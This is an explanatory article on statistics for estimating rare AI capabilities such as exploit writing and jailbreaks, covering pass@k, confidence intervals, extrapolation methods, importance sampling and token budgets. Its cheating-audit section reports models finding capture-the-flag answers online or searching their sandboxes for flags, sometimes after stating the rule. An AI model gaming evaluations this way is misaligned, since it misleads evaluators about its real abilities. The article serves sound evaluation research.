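The models in these experiments are long obsolete, but retrying still helps current ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on chains of twenty coding requests, each building on the last. The models completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first attempt, and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts.

### Why pass@k often follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that on many benchmarks, the share of unsolved tasks fell roughly as a power law as k increased, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divided the share by about the same factor. This is odd, because the chance that a single task remains unsolved is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

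Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the pattern by the number of tasks with p close to zero. Let f(p) be the density of tasks at each success rate. The average share left unsolved after k attempts is then

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). When k is large, this is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller, so only the density near zero matters. Suppose that the density there is roughly c × p^(b−1), where c and b are positive constants. A smaller b means that more tasks crowd near zero. Substituting z = pk gives

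1 − pass@k ≈ c ∫₀^∞ e^(−pk) p^(b−1) dp = c Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number that doesn't depend on k. The result is a power law with exponent b.

For example, if b = 0.5 and the share of tasks with a success rate p below x is √x, then 10% of tasks have p below 1%, and 1% have p below 0.01%. Pass@1 is then 33.3%. The table compares this benchmark with one where p is 33.3% for every task.

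| Attempts per task | Unsolved if every p is 33.3% | Unsolved if p varies, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.9% |

In the last column, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually divides the unsolved share by about 3.2, the square root of ten. After 100 attempts, the model has solved most tasks with p well above 1% and few with p well below it. Since 10% of tasks have p below 1%, about 10% should remain unsolved, and the exact figure is 8.8%.

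Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues checked the explanation against data from Brown and colleagues' experiments with small models on 128 competition mathematics problems, and from repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models, or get past their safeguards, using 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average failure rate usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average fell faster than any power law. Attackers had jailbroken it on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of requests with p near zero to slow the fall.

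*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same formula and reports that exponents below 1 are more common. With such an exponent, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, even if the model could eventually solve every task, because a few nearly impossible tasks dominate the average.

On a graph of pass@k with k on a logarithmic scale, a jump in rare successes appears as a sideways shift of the curve. The chance of failure, e^(−pk), depends only on the product of p and k, so a new model that multiplies p by ten on all the hard tasks will do as well on them as the old model did with ten times as many attempts. Its curve is the old one moved left by a factor of ten. Brown and colleagues found that curves for models of the same family tend to have the same shape, shifted sideways. When they do, the size of the shift is a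 better guide to the change in rare successes than the vertical gap at k = 1.

The choice of k also changes how quickly models appear to improve with more training. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted curves to the negative logarithm of pass@k for small models on school mathematics. This quantity is close to the failure rate when most attempts succeed. Ten times as much training computation divided its improvable part by 1.3 for k = 1 and by 2.4 for k = 10,000. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found a similar interaction on programming problems, where models with more training gained more from each increase in k. The exact factors may not hold for the far larger models of 2026, but a forecast based on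 pass@1 could miss faster improvement at high k.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose a model's exploit works half the time on machines with a certain configuration and never on others. If 10% of machines have that configuration, p is 5% for a randomly chosen machine, and the formula gives a pass@10 of 40%. But an attacker who makes all ten attempts on the same machine succeeds only about 10% of the time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that hidden conditions shared between attempts can only lower pass@k below the formula's value and raise pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, above p^k. The paper recommends treating a pass^k above p^k as a warning that attempts are not independent.

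*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction for correlated attempts. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, k attempts are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred attempts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more attempts can never raise that above ten. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same correction by treating the attempts at one problem as a cluster, as statisticians do with survey answers from the same household.

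Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Brown and colleagues kept every attempt isolated and suggested that letting a model learn from earlier attempts could improve its results. A real attacker would keep notes, and if the tenth attempt builds on what the first nine discovered, the formula for independent attempts may underestimate the attacker's chances.

Benchmark pass@k also gives every task the same k, whereas attackers can often choose their targets. Suppose a model can exploit one flaw in 5% of attempts and another flaw never, and an attacker can't tell the two apart. Making 100 attempts on one flaw chosen at random gives a 49.7% chance of at least one success, which is also the average pass@100 of the two tasks. Making 50 attempts on each flaw raises that chance to 92.3%.

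Meir and colleagues analyze how to solve as many different tasks as possible with a fixed total number of attempts. They prove that the best policy, among those using independent attempts, is to try each unsolved task once, set aside the solved ones, and repeat. Pass@k for a typical target can therefore seriously understate the danger from an attacker who is willing to break into any target.

To use a success, someone has to recognize it among the k attempts. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k assumes an oracle that picks the best attempt. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of problems when the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to select from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token.

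Correct answers to mathematics problems are harder to identify without a proof checker. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then selected one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers. Neither method could find the rare correct answers, and the biggest improvement in the share of problems solved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

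Checkers can also reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. In the same study, 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on identical code. For 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions known to be correct. Wrongly accepted solutions distort pass@k more as k grows. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model that can't do a task has a 63% chance of appearing to solve it within 100 attempts.

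Attackers writing exploits have an unusually good way to check their attempts, because they can run each one on their own copy of the software and see whether it works. A high pass@k would be much less useful where testing an idea takes weeks in a laboratory.

### The criticism that pass@k is too forgiving

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving". His example in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* is a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it shows one particular number. Its pass@100 is 99.4%, but it fails on 95% of rolls. Brooker prefers pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for most purposes, because people want agents to work on the first try and many jobs have several steps that must all succeed.

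Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) state the criticism mathematically in a different paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*. As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% for any task with p above zero, however small. One of their sets of probability problems had only 30 possible answers, and a model without special training for them reached 100% after 8,192 attempts, which random guessing would also have achieved. Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting Cover@τ, the share of tasks on which p is at least some threshold τ. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with most of the weight on low ones. For k = 100, 99.4% of the weight falls on thresholds below 5%.

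*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes another problem with pass@k for agents that operate ordinary software. If a test never changes, a program that blindly replays one successful series of clicks would match the agent's pass@k, even though it would be useless as an office assistant.

These are good reasons not to advertise an assistant by its pass@100, but they are much weaker objections to using pass@k for dangerous abilities. Attackers can discard 95 failures in 100, and they use a working exploit by replaying one stored success. Guessing also helps little when success requires running code on the target and reading out a long secret string. Brooker accepts pass@k when tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is waiting on each attempt. An automated search for exploits usually meets the last two conditions.

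The value of k should come from a stated budget. As Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts, so repeated sampling matters only if it works within a feasible budget. None of the eight Pythia models they tested solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. An attacker with $5,000, using a model that costs $50 per attempt, can make 100 attempts, so k is 100. At that k, a success rate of one in a million per attempt gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding at all.

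Choosing a k far above any real budget can also hide the change that pass@k is supposed to reveal. In the worked example, pass@10,000 is nearly 100% for both the old and the new model. The 25-fold jump on the hard tasks is clear at k = 100, where the old model usually fails and the new one almost always succeeds. If evaluators publish the whole curve up to the stated budget, along with the number of attempts behind it, readers with smaller budgets can look up pass@k for their own k.

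## Estimating a success rate that is close to zero

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is only as accurate as the estimate of p, the success rate per attempt, used to calculate it. For dangerous abilities, p is often so small that a test contains at most one or two successes. Even a model that exploits a flaw in a quarter of its attempts would fail every attempt in about 6% of ten-attempt tests, and the obvious estimate of p from those tests would be zero.

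### What a small sample can rule out

A confidence interval is the range of values of p that are reasonably compatible with a result. To find it, we go through the possible values and discard those that would make the result too unlikely. The probability of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the highest value of p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

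Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence.

The upper bound is easy to approximate for larger n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With no successes in 100 attempts, p could be as high as about 3%, and with none in 1,000, it could be as high as about 0.3%. When Anthropic removed the two easiest bugs from its Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6 had no full exploits in 250 trials, but its success rate could still have been as high as 1.2%.

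If there were some successes, the interval also has a lower end above zero. Suppose a model succeeds twice in 300 attempts, an observed rate of 0.67%. If the true rate p were 2.4%, two or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. If p were 0.08%, two or more would occur equally rarely. The 95% interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, therefore runs from 0.08% to 2.4%, so the highest plausible rate is about 30 times the lowest.

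The same calculation shows how uncertain the 90-fold ratio in the original Firefox test is. Opus 4.6's two successes in 250 trials give an interval of about 0.1% to 2.9%, so Claude Mythos Preview's 72.4% is somewhere between 25 and 750 times higher. Mythos Preview was clearly much better, but two successes are too few to determine by how much.

Many evaluations use a simpler error bar, which comes from the central limit theorem (CLT):

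observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n).

For two successes in 300 attempts, the standard 95% confidence interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) runs from −0.25% to 1.6%, although a success rate can't be negative. For no successes, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and the intervals miss the true rate much more often when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of batches of 100 attempts contain no success, and each of those batches gives a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate.

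Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which gives 0.18% to 2.4% for two successes in 300, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every value of p as equally likely. This assumption matters when there are few data. After ten failures in ten attempts, the Bayesian posterior mean for p is still 1/12, or 8.3%, which is far too high for a task that no model has come close to solving.

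All these intervals assume that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 flaws make 300 attempts, and if none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the average success rate across the flaws. But if the ten attempts at a flaw always succeed or fail together, there are only 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10%.

### Telling 0.1% from 1%

To detect a tenfold jump, an evaluator might need to know whether a model's p is 0.1% or 1%. The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake for several test sizes. The second column gives the minimum number of successes for the evaluator to conclude that p is 1%.

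| Attempts | Successes needed | Chance of missing a true 1% | Chance of mistaking 0.1% for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 90.4% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 36.6% | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1 | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| 473 | 2 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 628 | 3 | 5.0% | 2.6% |

Keeping both chances at or below 5% takes at least 628 attempts. At two hours per attempt, the limit in ExploitGym's main test, they could take 1,256 hours of running time for a single flaw. Telling a success rate of 0.01% from one of 0.1% takes about ten times as many attempts.

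Comparing two models' success rates is harder than estimating one, because neither rate is known. Suppose an old model has no successes in 100 attempts and a new one has three. If the models were equally good, the new one would get all three successes by luck about 12% of the time. If the new model had five successes and the old one still had none, that chance would fall to about 3%.

Measuring a rate precisely takes even more attempts. The relative error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes, so an error of about 10% requires 100 successes, or 100/p attempts at a success rate of p. For a one-in-a-billion event, that is 100 billion attempts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates that are impractical to measure directly.

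### Predicting pass@k from a smaller budget

An evaluator may have ten attempts per task and want to know pass@1,000. The unbiased estimator of pass@k doesn't work here because it needs at least k attempts at each task. The simplest alternative is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points on the graph all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are more precise than others. Ordinary line fitting ignores both problems. The curve may also have one slope at small k and another at large k, where the hardest tasks dominate.

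A straight-line extrapolation can also exceed 100%. In the previous section's invented benchmark, where p varies across tasks, pass@1 is 33.3% and pass@10 is 73.0%. A line through those two points predicts a pass@100 of 160%, but the true value is 91.2%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across tasks:

1. Give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, choose the one with the fewest attempts.
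2. Assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β.
3. Find the values of α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A task with no successes in ten attempts counts as evidence for a low p, but the method doesn't set its p to zero.
4. Average the pass@k formula over the fitted curve, which gives pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function.

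The first step saves attempts because trying easy tasks adds little information about pass@k at large k. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts at a task with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)). This number peaks at p = 1/(2k), so someone predicting pass@1,000 should concentrate on tasks with a success rate of around 0.05%.

They tested the method on programming, mathematics and jailbreaking data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem. In one comparison, each method could use a total of 10,000 attempts across all the problems. Their method came closest to the true curves, while straight-line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, which sorts tasks into bins by their observed success rates, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

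The advantage looks even larger in a simulation with 64 tasks and only four attempts per task on average. The binning method's typical error for pass@1,000 was about 17 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for the beta method. But the simulated success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a special case of the beta distribution, so this was an easy test for the beta method.

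Impossible tasks are harder to account for. In another simulation, half the tasks had a p of 30% and half had a p of zero, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With too few attempts at the impossible tasks, the method treated them as merely difficult and predicted too many eventual successes. This could easily happen with exploits, since many of ExploitGym's flaws probably can't be exploited in the default setting. Kazdan and colleagues also could not check their predictions for tasks with a p below about one in 10,000.

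### Forecasting from the highest observed probabilities

A curve fitted to every task can be wrong about the few with the highest success rates, and an attacker may need only one of those. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) model only the top of the distribution, and they study prompts instead of tasks. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it makes the model produce a certain unwanted output. From a few hundred prompts, they try to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many thousands.

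1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the sample.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the highest marks the top 0.1%, the next marks the top 0.2%, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of this share. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, predicts such a line for many distributions.
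5. Extend the line to the top 1/n of prompts, and convert the score back into a probability.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the best in 1,000 has one in a thousand. Then −log₁₀ p has halved from 6 to 3. The method would forecast that it halves again to 1.5 for the best prompt in 10,000, a probability of 3.2%, and to 0.75 for the best in 100,000, a probability of 18%.

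Jones and colleagues tested this method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts were far off, so the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A bell curve fitted to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

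The gap was wider in forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a probability that no prompt in the sample had reached. As the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts, the new method's average error fell from 0.84 to 0.76 orders of magnitude, while the bell curve's rose from 3.3 to 4.0. More data about ordinary prompts did not correct the bell curve's mistaken assumption about extreme ones.

In most of these tests, the researchers looked for one specific output, because they could calculate the probability of a given text without having the model generate it. They can't do this for an exploit, which could take countless forms and depends on how the target program responds. They would have to estimate p for each prompt or target from repeated attempts, and a target with no successes would have no usable score. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500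 outputs per prompt. In three of four cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%.

The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the sample. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their prompts to the model's answers or when users find new applications for the model.

### Breaking a rare success into steps

In 2024, Google DeepMind proposed a series of fallback methods for agent tasks that a model had never completed. The main one divides a task into milestones. For each milestone, evaluators start the model with all earlier milestones complete and measure how often it reaches the next one. They then multiply these rates to estimate its success rate on the whole task.

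If a task has two steps and the model completes each 5% of the time, its overall success rate is 0.25%. In 100 attempts at the whole task, it will probably never succeed, and only about five attempts will reach the second step. Testing each step 100 times takes about as much work if the steps are equally long, and the resulting estimate of the overall success rate has nearly ten times lower variance.

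The method's weakness is that there may be other ways to do the task. Researchers later tried it on ten chains of small problems, mostly with GPT-4o. The estimates were generally accurate when a run counted as a success only if the model completed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were usually too low, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks. Since an attacker cares only about the final result, these underestimates make a model look safer than it is.

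If the model could not pass a milestone, an expert would choose the first helpful action from a list of the model's suggestions. The method multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), where i was the position of the chosen action. The estimate would halve at each step even if the expert always chose the top suggestion. For a task with 20 easy steps, the estimate would be about one in a million, even if the model could do every step unaided. As a last resort, the evaluators calculated the probability of the model writing out a human solution word for word, which ignores every other solution.

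An older technique, multilevel splitting, also multiplies probabilities but doesn't require anyone to define the steps. Software scores each sample by how close it came to the rare event, keeps the best samples, and makes varied copies of them that score at least as well. It then repeats this with a higher minimum score. If a tenth of the samples survive each round, six rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

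*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a version of this to language models with one to four layers. It estimates the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice, where that probability is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Older methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability.

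Multilevel splitting usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were about equally harmful, but the rival method could do better when underestimates were much more harmful. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by drawing samples from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then correcting for the difference. If the original model produces a text y with probability P(y) and the alternative produces it with probability Q(y), each occurrence of the event counts as P(y)/Q(y) instead of 1. The average of these weights is correct in the long run, because

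Σ Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y) = Σ P(y),

where the sums run over all texts in which the event occurs.

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the alternative distribution makes every text that contains it 100,000 times as likely. The event now occurs in 10% of samples, and each occurrence has a weight of 1/100,000. A thousand samples will contain about 100 occurrences, giving an estimate of (100/100,000)/1,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million samples for the same precision.

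The method can fail badly if the alternative distribution favors only some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose there are two ways, each with a probability of one in two million. If the alternative raises the first to 10% and leaves the second unchanged, nearly every batch of 1,000 samples will miss the second and give about half the true probability. If a batch does include the second, that one sample has a weight of 1, so the estimate is about a thousand times too high. The estimates are still correct on average, but almost all of them are wrong, and nothing in a typical batch reveals the problem.

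*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) obtains the alternative distribution from an altered copy of the model. The method balances making the event common against keeping the weights from becoming too uneven. The researchers tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In a typical test, the model continued the words "Once upon a time", and the event was the appearance of a particular token. The researchers could check their estimates because the model assigns a probability to that token at every step, even when it never appears.

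The method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability of an event in 50-token outputs to within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million samples, as the rule of three predicts. An estimate of zero is never within a factor of ten of the true probability p, so 95% of batches must contain at least one success, which takes about 3/p samples.

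Even counting the computing time needed to alter the model, Yang and colleagues report savings of more than 800-fold for these events. The method isn't worthwhile for more common events. For one with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 60 times as much computing time as ordinary sampling. The method also helped less with events that could happen in more ways. It reduced the number of samples by up to 2,090-fold when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but by at most 196-fold when they could appear in any order.

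*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. According to Yang and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for probabilities around one in 10,000. But it requires examples of the harmful output, which are hard to collect for rarer events.

Importance sampling would be much harder on agent tasks than in any of these tests. A sample's weight is the product of one factor per token. If the two distributions differ by 1% at every token in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ over 10,000. Until someone shows that importance sampling works for outputs of that length, a developer who wants to know how often a model can write an exploit has to rely mainly on repeated attempts.

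### False successes

So far, the calculations have assumed that every recorded success is real. If the checker wrongly passes a fraction f of failed attempts, the recorded success rate is

p + (1 − p) × f.

The table shows what happens if f is 0.5%.

| True success rate | Recorded success rate | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 8.7% |
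| 0.5% | 1.0% | 49.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.55% | 90.9% |

A checker that is good enough for ordinary tasks can therefore be useless for rare successes. If p is 0.5%, about half of the recorded successes are false. Running more attempts doesn't help, because the number of false successes grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

False successes can also hide a real jump. In the last two rows, the true success rate differs by a factor of ten, but the recorded rate differs by a factor of only 1.8.

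An evaluator who knows f exactly can subtract its effect, but a small f is hard to measure because wrong passes are rare. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 failed attempts with no wrong passes. Inspecting the recorded successes is much easier. If 1,000 attempts yield ten successes, someone can read all ten transcripts.

### The 2026 cheating audit

A checker can also record a false success while working as designed. In a capture-the-flag task, it usually only compares the submitted flag with the correct one, so a model that finds the flag on the internet passes.

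Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined how often models cheat. They gave 22 models web search and one attempt at each of 23 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark. The tasks came from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. A language model read every transcript for signs of cheating, a program searched for suspicious commands, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. Looking for a published solution or searching the model's own sandbox for the flag counted as cheating, but reading about general techniques did not.

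The models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Only one model never cheated, and it didn't pass any tasks. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 19, 15 of them without cheating. Two earlier audits of Cybench had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues say the difference is partly because they defined cheating more broadly and partly because they didn't tell the models not to cheat.

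Some of the 37.1% of passes that were flagged may still reflect real ability. The audit flagged any search meant to find the solution, but a model may have found nothing useful and solved the task itself, or looked up an answer it could have worked out. When the researchers repeated the test with an instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, the average share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight such solutions to 20. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a difference of up to four tasks could be luck, but Opus 4.8 gained 12.

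A stricter instruction that threatened automatic failure reduced the number of passes with cheating to 11 out of 185. It mainly stopped web searches. The number of tasks in which a model searched its sandbox for the answer rose slightly, from 15 to 20. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

These rates are high enough for false passes to outnumber real successes when real successes are rare. Without any instruction, 78 of 506 attempts (15%) passed with cheating, which is 30 times the value of f in the table above. Even under the strictest instruction, the rate was 2.2%. If all the passes at that lower rate were false, and a model with a true success rate of 0.5% cheated as often, about four in five of its recorded successes would be false.

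How much a shortcut distorts the estimated success rate depends on the kind of shortcut. Some exploits in ExploitGym used a different flaw from the assigned one, and an attacker could still use them. A flag copied from a website is no help against a new target.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend blocking ways to cheat, for instance by disabling internet access and using unpublished tasks, and reporting clean successes separately from all passes. Separate reporting matters most when there are few successes. If a model succeeds twice in 300 attempts and one of those answers was copied, the lower end of the interval for p falls from 0.08% to 0.008%. If both were copied, the lower end is zero and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%.

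## Token and turn budgets in long agent tasks

Pass@k treats p, the success rate of a single attempt, as fixed, but p depends on when the evaluator ends the attempt. If a model needs at least 20 million tokens to break into a network, its p is zero under a limit of 10 million, and a thousand attempts under that limit will all fail. An evaluator with a fixed amount of computing can use it for more attempts or for longer ones, and this choice can determine whether the evaluation reveals a dangerous ability.

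### A chain of 20 steps

Suppose that an attack has 20 steps and that the first failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability q, the model completes the whole attack with probability q²⁰. The mean number of steps it completes is

q + q² + … + q²⁰ = q(1 − q²⁰) / (1 − q),

because completing step i requires success on all of the first i steps.

| Success rate per step | Mean steps completed | Full completions |
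|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12.2% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 35.8% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 81.8% |

Raising q from 80% to 90% doubles the mean number of completed steps but makes full completions ten times as common. A chart of the mean shows steady progress, even though the average number of attempts an attacker needs for one full completion falls from 87 to eight.

Now suppose the model can repeat a failed step, as long as it stays within a limit on its total number of actions. If each action succeeds 80% of the time, a small change in the limit greatly changes the chance that the model finishes the task.

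| Limit on actions | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 25 | 61.7% |
| 30 | 97.4% |
| 40 | over 99.9% |

One attempt with 40 actions almost always succeeds. Two fresh attempts with 20 actions each allow the same total but succeed only 2.3% of the time, because the second attempt starts again from step one. Fresh attempts can be better when mistakes are permanent. If the model locks itself out of an account, or settles on a wrong theory and never drops it, extra actions achieve nothing and a fresh attempt helps more.

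### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts per task, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software gave the model feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of an attempt grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary.

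The researchers then used the same attempts to calculate what would happen if they split a fixed budget into ten equal parts and counted a task as solved when any part succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts overtake one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
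| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

The percentages are for the largest budget on each benchmark. Splitting helped a lot only on the first two, where the model answers questions without tools. In the other three, the model works in a computer environment, and a short attempt often ends before it has made much progress. When the token budget was below the total in the last column, one long attempt worked better than splitting.

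The benefit of splitting the budget into shorter attempts also shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with a single long attempt even at the largest budget, but the test used only 12 problems, so each one counts for about eight percentage points. If the trend holds, pass@k calculated from short attempts will understate the abilities of new models more than it did those of old ones.

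### Successes that appear only at large budgets

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each organization tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns, where a turn is one response by the model, usually containing a command. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero on them.

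AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. The blog post gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, doubling the budget multiplies successes most when they are rare. The first doubling would make them about twice as frequent, but the last would make them only about 1.2 times as frequent.

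Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their token limits with scores at the limits evaluators usually use. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, and on Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limit was already about 16 million, raising it to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase in the limit also added only 0.3. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

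To judge whether a budget T is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast the score y was still rising at the end:

(y(T) − y(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

One study counted a model as having plateaued when it gained less than one point per tenfold increase in token budget. By this standard, all ten models examined on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Because the test uses an average, it can miss a large gain on a single task. If the success rate on one of the 71 tasks went from zero to 20% in the final doubling and nothing else changed, the score would rise by 0.28 points. The formula gives 0.94, so the curve would count as flat even though a new ability had appeared. Checking each task separately avoids this.

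McFadyen and colleagues broke their results down by task to see whether newer models solve more tasks, solve the same tasks more often, or solve them with fewer tokens. Each new generation could solve more tasks on all five benchmarks and on the cyber tasks. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains were concentrated on the hardest problems. Models also became more consistent on every benchmark except HealthBench, while token savings were more uneven.

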